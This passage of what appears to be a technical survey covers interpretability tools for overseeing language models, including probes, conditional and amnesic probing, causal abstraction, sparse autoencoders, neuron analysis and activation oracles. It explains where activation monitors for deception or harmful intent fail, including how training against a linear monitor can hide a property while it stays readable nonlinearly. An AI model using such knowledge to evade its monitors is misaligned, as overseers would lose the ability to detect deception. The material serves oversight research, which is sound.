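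L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1, given their activations),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. With about 950,000 words and 45 tags, the first block was 0.1% of the data and cost about 5,200 bits. The code is short if the probe learns the rule from few examples.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers. The lengths are for the variational code, in thousands of bits.

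| Activations | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Length: real tags | Length: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

On the input word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because a word's identity always determines its random tag but not always its real one. The description length was still longer for the random tags, because memorising thousands of arbitrary tags takes a large probe. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on these vectors was higher for the random tags in eight, while the description length was longer for them in all ten. The online code gave similar results.

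The method separates trained from untrained networks less sharply. On another set of part-of-speech data, the variational code was 209,000 bits long for ELMo's first layer and 273,000 for a version with random weights above the word vectors. In a test of whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random second layer than for the trained one, though the online code was shorter for the trained one. Researchers still have to choose the kind of probe and how to encode its weights, so description length reduces the dependence on the probe but does not remove it. The online code is also useful to an overseer with few labels, because it measures how quickly a probe learns from a small number of examples.

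### Subtracting what the input already gives

A probe's score also needs a baseline. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that probing both ELMo's layers and its input word vectors, then subtracting one score from the other, can hide the information that the layers add.

Suppose half the words in a text are nouns and half are verbs. One word in five is "love", which is a noun half the time, and every other word is either always a noun or always a verb. A probe that predicts the part of speech from the word alone has a loss of 1 bit on each "love" and none elsewhere, so its average loss is 0.2 bits. Now suppose an activation records whether "love" is a noun or a verb and is zero for every other word. A probe on this activation is perfect on "love" but no better than chance on the rest, so its average loss is 0.8 bits. Subtracting one loss from the other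 makes the activation 0.6 bits worse than the word, even though it contains the only information about part of speech that the word lacks.

Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0]).

X is the text, φ(X) is the activation, B is the baseline, and the square brackets join two vectors end to end. Perf is a probe's performance on held-out data. The second probe receives zeros in place of the activation. If performance is the negative of the loss, the difference in the example is 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2 bits, which is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the word is known. In general, the difference estimates how much usable information the activation adds to the baseline.

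Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to ELMo with linear probes. By plain subtraction, the first layer contained 0.20 bits more about part of speech than the input vectors, and the second layer 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the apparent difference between the layers. In RoBERTa, a later transformer model, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the deeper layers when measured by plain subtraction. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the input vectors fades. For names and sentiment, conditional probing didn't change the results.

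The right baseline depends on the claim. An overseer who claims that a probe detects something not evident from the text should use the text as the baseline B, in a form the probe can take as input. Even a large conditional score does not show whether later layers use the information.

### From decodable to used

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting it. They took BERT's final vector for each word and trained a linear classifier to predict the property, such as whether the word begins a phrase. They edited every vector to remove the directions the classifier relied on, then trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this until a linear classifier was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and counted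 how often it still predicted the right word. Before any deletion, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word prediction after deletion | After deleting as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
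| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Deleting random directions shows how much damage comes from losing any directions at all. Deleting part-of-speech information did far more damage, so the output layer appears to depend on it. A linear probe could also find phrase boundaries well above the baseline, but deleting that information did no harm. Across the study's six properties, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by deletion.

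Deletion may also remove other properties that correlate with the target. To check, Elazar and colleagues gave the deleted part-of-speech tag back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97.3%, which suggests that the deletion removed little else that mattered, although the retraining accounts for some of the gain.

The finding about phrase boundaries holds only for one task at one point in the network. In this test, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, as BERT's training does, deleting information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random deletion lowered it only to 57.3%. Earlier layers may also have already used the boundaries. And because the method deletes only what linear classifiers can find, the network could still be using a nonlinear encoding of the property. The result for grammatical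 relations is also hard to interpret, because the method removed 738 of the vector's 768 directions. Accuracy fell to 7%, but removing 738 random directions was enough to cut it to 12%.

### Being wrong about something

Philosophers of cognitive science usually require more of a representation than carrying information and having effects. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) applies three of their criteria to language models. Under these criteria, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to do its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property, meaning they can be wrong about a particular input.

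Harding's example is a version of BERT that judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One possible explanation is that BERT misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an activation can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun. If changing the activation to stand for "noun" corrected the verdict, the explanation would have good support.

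A successful probe meets the first criterion. To test whether the model uses the information, Harding proposes an intervention that makes every plausible probe less certain about the property and leaves the activation otherwise unchanged. If the model's output gets worse, the model was using the information. A probe is plausible if the rest of the network could decode the activation the way the probe does. If the rest of the network is linear, for example, only linear probes qualify. Matching the network is a better reason to restrict a probe than a general preference for simplicity, although Harding leaves open which probes qualify for a real network.

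The criterion of misrepresentation matters for probes meant to reveal what a model takes to be true. If the training data contains only statements that the model judges correctly, "true" and "true according to the model" have the same labels, so a probe for either will fit. Researchers can distinguish the two only by including statements that the model judges incorrectly.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

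A more precise test than deletion is to replace an internal value in one run with the value from another and check whether the model behaves as a hypothesis predicts. For example, a network might receive four items and have to answer yes if the left and right pairs both match or if neither does. The hypothesis is that it first computes whether the left pair matches, then compares that result with whether the right pair matches. In the first run, the input is A, A, B, C, where only the left pair matches, so the answer is no. In the second, the input is D, E, F, F, where the left pair does not match. The experimenter then copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds whether the left pair matches from the second run into the first. Under the hypothesis, the network should now answer yes, as if neither pair matched. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after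 which the network gives the answer the hypothesised algorithm would give.

The relevant part of an activation is rarely a neat set of neurons. Researchers therefore train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They swap some of the coordinates and then convert the result back into an activation. The map is usually a rotation, which assumes that the network stores each variable along a few directions. The theory behind the test, called causal abstraction, allows any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test empty: a suitable map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

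- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is wide and deep enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map to work like a lookup table. Countably many inputs give countably many activations, and each activation identifies its input. Because there are uncountably many real numbers, the map can be built so that each new coordinate also identifies the whole input. The coordinate assigned to "the left pair matches" therefore determines whether the left pair matches, regardless of what the network has computed.

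A swap then combines coordinates from different inputs into a mixture that never occurs in normal use. The mixture still contains enough information to determine the algorithm's answer. By the third assumption, some activations make the rest of the network output that answer, and there are uncountably many of them. The map can therefore send each mixture to an unused activation that produces the right answer. In the example, it sends the mixture of the two runs to an activation that makes the network output yes. Every swap succeeds because the algorithm's answers are built into the map, even if the network contains none of the algorithm's intermediate steps.

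Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments on networks that fail at the task, which the theorem does not cover. In one test sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. With a nonlinear map, swaps in Pythia language models with random weights perfectly matched a simple algorithm for this task. With a rotation, the match in the largest model they tested improved roughly as the model got better at the task, which is what a useful test should show.

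One reply is that a lookup table should fail on new cases. Sutter and colleagues found that their maps failed on test sentences with names absent from the maps' training data, but worked on new sentences with familiar names, even for random networks. The theorem does not explain why they worked. Held-out data is therefore too weak a check unless it differs from the training data in a way that would expose memorising.

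Another reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do store sequences this way. This makes linear maps a sensible default, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because most searches have used linear maps and would tend to miss variables stored nonlinearly.

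Linear maps are not always safe either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. With a more flexible type of linear map, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even a perfect match under interventions does not show where in the network a variable sits.

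Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the features are linear. In other cases, they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers who moved from probes to interventions to escape the dispute over simple and strong probes now face the same problem.

### What a success licenses

A good score on held-out data is a lower bound on how well the probe's function class can extract the property from those activations on similar data. For example, the phrase-start probe shows that a linear classifier can label about 85% of words correctly from BERT's final vectors on similar English text.

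This bound is enough for a monitor that only has to flag traffic like its test data. Claiming that the model has worked out that a request is harmful requires more evidence, namely a comparison with what the same kind of probe could do from the words alone. Claiming that the model refused because it had worked this out also requires an intervention that changes the refusal, and the map used to intervene must be too simple to supply the answer itself.

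## What do linear probes, small classifiers and sparse autoencoders miss?

The mathematical form of each method limits what it can find. A linear probe's score rises or falls steadily along one direction in the model's activations, so the probe misses properties that follow any other pattern. A small neural network can fit many of those patterns but needs more labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but it loses part of every activation it reconstructs.

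### Features as directions

Linear probes suit a network that stores each high-level concept as a direction in its activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks do this. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) quotes a version from Chris Olah of Anthropic in which concepts combine by addition. For example, the activation for informal feedback would contain a vector for "feedback" plus a vector for "informal writing style". A vector's length represents the concept's intensity, so a text that might be about Monday would have a shorter Monday vector than one that certainly is. Networks store every concept this way under the strong form of the hypothesis, and some concepts under the weak form.

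There is good evidence for the weak form. Linear probes find many properties, and steering, which adds a well-chosen vector to a model's activations, can change its output in predictable ways. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues edited the input to every layer of several language models to remove all the information linear classifiers could use to identify parts of speech. LLaMA-7B's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, but stayed at 0.69 when they deleted random directions instead. The model evidently relied on part-of-speech information in a form that linear classifiers can also use. Some of the increase may have other causes, since a cruder deletion method raised the loss to 3.24 bits.

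A linear probe can miss information that a model encodes linearly if the probe is trained with the wrong labels. This happened with a transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs. The model was given only lists of moves, never the board. Nonlinear probes could recover the contents of each square from its activations, and editing the activations to change those contents changed the moves it predicted. Linear probes trained to label each square "black", "white" or "empty" failed, so the model seemed to encode the board nonlinearly. In 2023 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found that linear probes could recover the board if the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move.

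The relabelling matters because the player to move changes during the game. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black exactly when mt = +1. As in the coin example, this is a product of two ±1 values, so a linear probe cannot compute the colour from m and t, even though it can recover each of them. A probe restricted to black's turns would have succeeded, because t is then constant.

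A linear probe can therefore fail because the overseer's labels don't match the distinctions the model encodes. In Othello there were few other labels to try, but for a property like deception, an overseer may have little idea which labels would match.

### Rings, onions and direction reuse

Some features need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues, cited by Hewitt, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a ring. On an idealised ring of seven evenly spaced days, the score along the Monday direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates Monday from the other days, and a similar probe works for any other day. But no straight line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, so a linear probe for "days with a Monday-Wednesday-Friday class" would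 fail. Seven working probes, one for each day, would also not be enough to show, without further analysis, that the model had arranged the days in a ring.

Features in image models can also span several dimensions. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a "rabbit" feature with the ears in one part of a small subspace and the face in another. A probe could detect rabbits along one direction and miss this structure.

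Rings are only a mild problem for linear probes, since two linear measurements recover the position on the ring. Csordás and colleagues found a harder case in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. These networks use an onion-like code, which stores the token at each position at a particular order of magnitude rather than in its own direction. Tokens stored at larger magnitudes obscure those stored at smaller ones, so the larger ones have to be identified and subtracted first, and a linear probe cannot carry out these steps.

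Hewitt looked for similar behaviour in ordinary language models. In one experiment, Hewitt trained a single steering vector together with four strengths at which to add it, and each strength steered the model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment. In another, two vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task. These results contradict both parts of Olah's version, since making a vector longer changed which behaviour it produced, and adding two vectors did not combine their effects.

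Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, and ordinary text may never produce activations like them. Hewitt argues that vectors from sparse autoencoders or averaged activations are not obviously more natural, and asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define it. The experiments test how a network responds to added vectors, so they don't show how often it stores its own information this way. But they show that the network can treat one direction as several signals, which a linear probe along that direction could not separate.

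### When every linear classifier fails

Belrose and colleagues proved that a linear classifier can distinguish classes of inputs, such as lies and honest answers, with a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if the average activations differ between classes. When the averages are equal, the activations are said to *linearly guard* the property that defines the classes. The result assumes a convex loss, meaning one that bends upward as a function of the classifier's score, as log loss does.

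A linear classifier scores an activation x as s = w·x + b, where w is the weights and b is a constant. A class with mean activation μ has mean score w·μ + b. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over the class is at least the loss at that mean score. If every class has the same μ, they all have the same mean score, so the classifier's average loss is no lower than if it gave that score to every input.

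For the other direction, take two classes with means μ₁ and μ₀, and let p be the share of inputs in the first. The best constant guess gives that class a probability of p. Now let the weights move slightly away from zero. The slope of the log loss with respect to the weights is

−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

If the class means μ₀ and μ₁ differ, a small step in the direction of μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, so a linear classifier can beat the constant guess.

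The theorem gives a method of erasure, also called LEACE, which makes the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a property with two classes, it removes at most one direction. After it was applied to BERT's vectors for short biographies, logistic regression could predict a person's gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. To erase part of speech, Belrose and colleagues removed 17 dimensions from BERT's activations. The method Elazar and colleagues had used for amnesic probing removed 360 in the same test and still left some of the information linearly readable.

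Even under this guarantee, a linear score can carry some signal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal means do not force AUROC to 0.5, because AUROC depends on ranking. Suppose four lies score 1, 1, 1 and −3 along some direction, and every honest answer scores 0. Both classes have a mean of 0, but the lie scores higher in three-quarters of the lie–honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

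Classes with the same mean can still differ in other ways, and nonlinear classifiers can use those differences to recover far more than linear probes can. In the two-coin example, both classes have a mean of zero, but a classifier that can multiply the two coins' values gets every label right. An overseer who checked an erasure only with linear probes could therefore think the property was gone when a nonlinear classifier could still recover it.

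A model's later layers also read its activations nonlinearly. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes erasing a measure of how spread out an object looks in the sky. A linear probe explained 90% of the variation in this measure before the erasure and none afterwards. One attention step later, a linear probe could read the measure almost as well as it could without the erasure. The researchers fitted the eraser to an average over tokens, so individual tokens may still have held the information in linear form. They could not tell whether the model had recomputed the measure or formed a different representation of it.

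Belrose and colleagues note that earlier erasers fitted against one type of nonlinear classifier did not work well against others. They conjecture that, in general, no practical method can hide a property from all nonlinear classifiers without damaging the activations, unless someone knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activations could contain the property in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to find something that no efficient classifier could find.

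Methods designed for nonlinear erasure have since left little that the tested classifiers could recover. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three kinds of nonlinear probe predicted gender from edited biographies with accuracy at most 3.1 percentage points above that of always guessing the more common gender. On another dataset, where guessing is right 50.1% of the time, a four-layer network recovered the erased property 52.9% of the time, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each activation by the most similar training examples, did so 57.3% of the time. Testing several kinds of classifier therefore gives a better estimate of how much information remains after erasure.

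### A feature that only a small network could find

A puzzle set by BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, shows how a linear probe can fail completely on an ordinary property. The puzzle supplies a small network that detects eight features of short texts, including whether they mention food, a person or a country, with at least 95% accuracy on each. Solvers have to find which feature breaks the linear pattern at the second layer, where each activation has 64 numbers.

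One solver trained a linear probe and a small neural network for every feature. On seven of them, both had an AUROC of at least 0.995. On "country", the linear probe scored 0.487 and the small network scored 0.987.

The solver first checked whether "country" was a simple combination of two other features, such as "food or person, but not both". None of 63 such combinations matched it more than 51.2% of the time. Texts that mentioned countries did not form a single cluster either, since assigning each text to the nearer class mean was right only 49.5% of the time. But their activation vectors tended to be shorter, and ranking texts by shortness gave an AUROC of 0.79.

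A quadratic probe, which may use squares and products of its inputs, then scored 0.973. Almost all of its success came from a single axis, which was close to the direction that the linear probe for food had found. The network used this one axis for two unrelated features:

| | No food mentioned | Food mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Country mentioned | slightly negative | slightly positive |
| No country mentioned | strongly negative | strongly positive |

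The sign of the value along this axis shows whether the text mentions food, and its distance from zero shows whether the text mentions a country. All four combinations were about equally common in the data. If the strongly negative values balance the strongly positive ones, the mean for texts without a country is zero. It is also zero for texts with one, so by the theorem behind LEACE, no linear classifier along this axis can beat a constant guess. However, the square of the value alone predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.976.

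BlueDot built the puzzle around an exception, in a network far smaller than a language model, so it does not show how often such codes occur. The solver also trained a new network to detect the eight features while preventing a linear probe from reading "country" at one layer. The linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.519, but a small network used as a probe still scored 0.974, and the new network remained about 95% accurate on every feature. Developers who train a model against a linear monitor could unintentionally get a similar result, in which the monitor's score improves but the information remains in the activations.

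### The price of extra capacity

A small network can find codes like this because its hidden units transform the input nonlinearly before the network computes the final score. One unit might respond to strongly positive values on the food axis and another to strongly negative ones, and together they identify texts without a country. The overseer does not have to guess beforehand that the square of the value on this axis matters.

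A small classifier can go wrong in more ways than a linear probe because it has many more parameters. A linear probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 trained parameters, and adding one hidden layer of 100 units raises this to about 410,000. With a thousand labelled examples, such a network can easily memorise chance patterns in its training data. In Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, adding a large hidden layer mostly improved the probe's ability to memorise random labels.

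A probe needs more labels when it has to consider more possible rules. Suppose each of the 4,096 numbers were +1 or −1 at random, and the label always equalled one of them. An irrelevant number matches N labels by chance with probability 1/2^N, so after 12 examples about one irrelevant number would still match every label. If the label might instead equal the product of two numbers, the probe would have to consider about 8.4 million pairs, and it would take 23 examples to reduce the chance matches to about one. The number of labels needed less than doubles, but the number of candidates to search grows about two-thousandfold. Real activations are noisy, and small networks can represent many other rules, so both numbers are much higher in practice.

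The puzzle's solver kept the probe smaller by first reducing the 64 numbers to the eight directions in which the activations varied most. A full quadratic probe on eight numbers has 44 inputs, compared with 2,144 for all 64. This shortcut works only if the property affects at least one of the retained directions. A rare signal of deception might vary too little to be retained.

Extra capacity also doesn't make up for cases the labels don't cover. In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, a nonlinear probe trained only on ally trials would have faced the same ambiguity as the linear one, with more functions that could fit the data. A small network is most useful when the overseer has varied examples of the property and checks that the network outperforms a linear probe on new kinds of data.

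### How a sparse autoencoder loses information

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different problem, called superposition. Networks seem to store more features than their activations have dimensions, using directions that are nearly perpendicular. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, so a probe reading one direction also picks up about 1/64 of every other active feature. If 100 others are active at the same strength, their combined noise is typically about 0.16 times the signal. Superposition therefore works as long as few features are active at once, and an SAE uses this sparsity to separate them.

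An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into feature strengths f, and a decoder, which uses a dictionary of directions to turn the strengths back into an approximate activation x̂:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c.

W and b are the encoder's weights and constants, each column of D is a dictionary direction, and c is a constant vector. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the simplest version, training minimises

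‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty with weight λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features for every activation, and nobody could interpret the result.

The sparsity penalty used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) shrinks strong features and removes weak ones. If an activation contains one dictionary direction of length 1 at strength a, and the SAE reconstructs it at strength f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf. This is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 appears as 0.8 and a feature of strength 0.15 does not appear. Newer designs avoid shrinking the strong features. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest values, and JumpReLU SAEs keep every value above a learned threshold, but both still drop weaker features.

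The dictionary may also lack a direction for the property. Leaving out a feature of strength a that occurs in a fraction q of activations adds roughly qa² to the average error. A feature of strength 10 that occurs once in a million activations contributes 0.0001, while a feature of strength 0.1 that occurs in 5% of them contributes 0.0005. A dictionary with room for only one would learn the weaker, more common feature. The behaviours that most worry overseers may be rare in the training text, so the dictionary could omit their features. A linear probe would avoid this bias if someone could supply labelled examples of the rare feature.

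A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can lack a direction for a property even when that property is common and easy to read with a linear probe. Suppose a model represents animals by qualities such as size, furriness and danger, and its later layers read both these qualities and the identity of particular animals. Either the quality directions or the animal directions are enough to reconstruct the activations. The sparsity penalty favours describing an elephant with a single "elephant" direction over adding up several qualities. The resulting dictionary could omit "dangerous", though a linear probe trained on that label would find it. SAEs therefore rely on the linear representation hypothesis and also on the features of interest being the parts that add up to the activation.

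A sparse autoencoder's encoder can miss a feature even when the dictionary contains its direction. Suppose activations lie on a flat map and the dictionary has three directions, east, north and north-east. An activation of any length along one of these directions can be coded with a single feature. The encoder scores the north-east feature as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where x₁ is the distance east and x₂ the distance north, and turns it on if the score is positive. Keeping the feature off for eastward activations of every length requires w₁ ≤ 0 and b ≤ 0, and keeping it off for northward ones also requires w₂ ≤ 0. But then the score is never positive for a north-east activation, so the feature never turns on. A slower procedure that compared the three one-feature codes would get every case right.

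In practice, a sparse autoencoder's encoder turns some features on when it shouldn't and leaves off others that should be on. The information is present and the dictionary could express it, but the encoder computes each feature with a weighted sum followed by a threshold, which cannot always find the best code.

Researchers can estimate how much an SAE misses in total by replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that this replacement at one layer usually left a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda replied that the conversion into computing power is hard to do well. The estimate also concerns the SAEs of 2024 and prediction over all kinds of text, so it can't show whether the missing part contains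 a particular fact.

Good summary scores are not enough to validate a sparse autoencoder (SAE). When researchers trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, the usual scores often did not show whether an SAE had captured anything the network learned.

### Sparse features as inputs to a probe

If an SAE separates concepts cleanly, its features should be good inputs for a probe, especially when labels are scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. The tasks included deciding whether a headline had been on a front page, whether one sentence implied another and which sport an athlete played. Most experiments used last-token activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and the main results also held for a Llama model.

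For each task, the researchers ran the training texts through an SAE and chose the 16 or 128 features whose average strengths differed most between the two classes. They fitted a logistic regression to those features. The SAEs had dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million directions. The competing methods used the original activations and included logistic regression, logistic regression on a reduced set of directions, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks.

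Kantamneni and colleagues compared two hypothetical practitioners, one with SAE probes available and one without. Each picked the best method for each task on validation data and then used it on test data, because choosing by test results would have favoured whichever method had the most versions. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner with access to SAE probes chose one on 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

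The researchers then tested conditions in which the concepts the SAE had already learned should help. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes had no average advantage in either case, although the practitioner chose them on up to 40 tasks. In a separate comparison, the researchers randomly mislabeled up to half of the training examples, and SAE probes again did no better than logistic regression.

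On eight tasks, the test data differed in kind from the training data, for example by being in another language, and SAE probes again often did worse than logistic regression. The SAE probe for detecting the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms and one for scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on the changed data by 0.024. Reading an SAE probe's features can therefore reveal why it fails, even if it is no more accurate than logistic regression.

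Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025 for probes that detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, including on kinds of prompts that weren't in their training data, while probes trained on a few SAE features did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

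Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests all begin with a labelled property, and that the main use of an SAE is to find concepts nobody thought to label. This is a real advantage over probes. An auditor who doesn't suspect that a model tracks whether it is being evaluated cannot train a probe for that, but might notice an SAE feature that is active on test-like prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues examined two such uses, finding misleading correlations in datasets and finding bad labels. SAEs looked promising for both, but simple methods without an SAE then achieved similar results. However, those datasets each came with a specific question to answer, so the comparison only partly tests open-ended discovery.

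Work on SAEs continued in 2026, with lower expectations. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called them a valuable tool and described a version that works with averages over a conversation turn. In December, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down into interpretable components. The team now gives more attention to near-term safety work, such as detecting misaligned intentions that a model does not verbalize. In his *Thinking in Silico* interview, Balsam predicts that no single tool will win. For the residual stream, he favours methods that allow features to span several dimensions, and he considers the MLPs fairly easy to study already.

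### Could a reader be as simple as one neuron?

SAEs became popular partly because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, and researchers took this as a sign of superposition. If neurons do have clear meanings, an overseer could read some concepts by setting a threshold on a single neuron's activation, which is simpler than a linear probe and needs no training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from SAE features.

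*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that when a neuron seems to respond to unrelated things, there is usually an ordinary explanation. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" might grow to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These shares depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

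Others were less convinced by the essay. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

Goodfire, where Cammarata works, followed the essay with experiments. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in a larger Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of individual neurons. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

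*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) uses the same 2.9% limit to compare 23 models. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token, or about 14,000. The largest needed a smaller share, 21.5%, but that was about 286,000 neurons. Someone trying to explain everything a large model does on one token would therefore have to read a great many neurons, even if each one were clear. An overseer looking for one property may need far fewer.

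Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it adds the name "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts usually depended on many neurons, though most of these represented something related to the fact.

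In the same example, an overseer who read only that neuron could infer that "John" is a likely next word, but not whether the conversation is about hacking or the Bible. A neuron can have one clear function that doesn't match the distinction an overseer needs. The finding that most neurons have one function also doesn't imply that most concepts have their own neuron. A concept might depend on a combination of several such neurons, in which case a linear or nonlinear probe would be the simplest tool that could find it.

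An overseer who finds interpretable neurons may also learn little from them about the residual stream, where most probes operate. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that compressing information is more necessary in the residual stream than in MLP neurons. If so, a threshold on one MLP neuron could work, but one number from the residual stream would still mean nothing by itself.

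In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. They trained no classifier, and instead selected neurons based on each neuron's description, the passages that activated it most, and the words it promoted. These neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An overseer could therefore start with neurons when no labels are available, but would usually do better to train a probe if good labels exist.

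## How much can language models that read activations recover?

A probe predicts only one property. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) answer in words, so one trained model can report many properties, including some that nobody thought to label. But a language model can also write a fluent answer that depends little on the activation, so the overseer has to work out which parts to believe.

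### Training an activation oracle

An activation oracle is usually a copy of the model under study, called the target, with some extra trained weights. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues built, the oracle's prompt gives a layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, they add each activation v to the oracle's own vector h at the matching placeholder:

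h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The bars stand for a vector's length. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from any layer reach the oracle at a similar scale. The rescaling also prevents the oracle from using any information the target stores only in the length of its activation.

The training set had about a million examples. In some, the target was given a system prompt, such as an instruction to act like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer a question about the assistant's tone. Others were existing classification datasets turned into yes-or-no questions. The rest needed no labels. The oracle received up to 20 consecutive activations and had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after them. Adding this last task improved most scores even when the total number of examples stayed at 400,000. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters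 and 90 for one with 70 billion.

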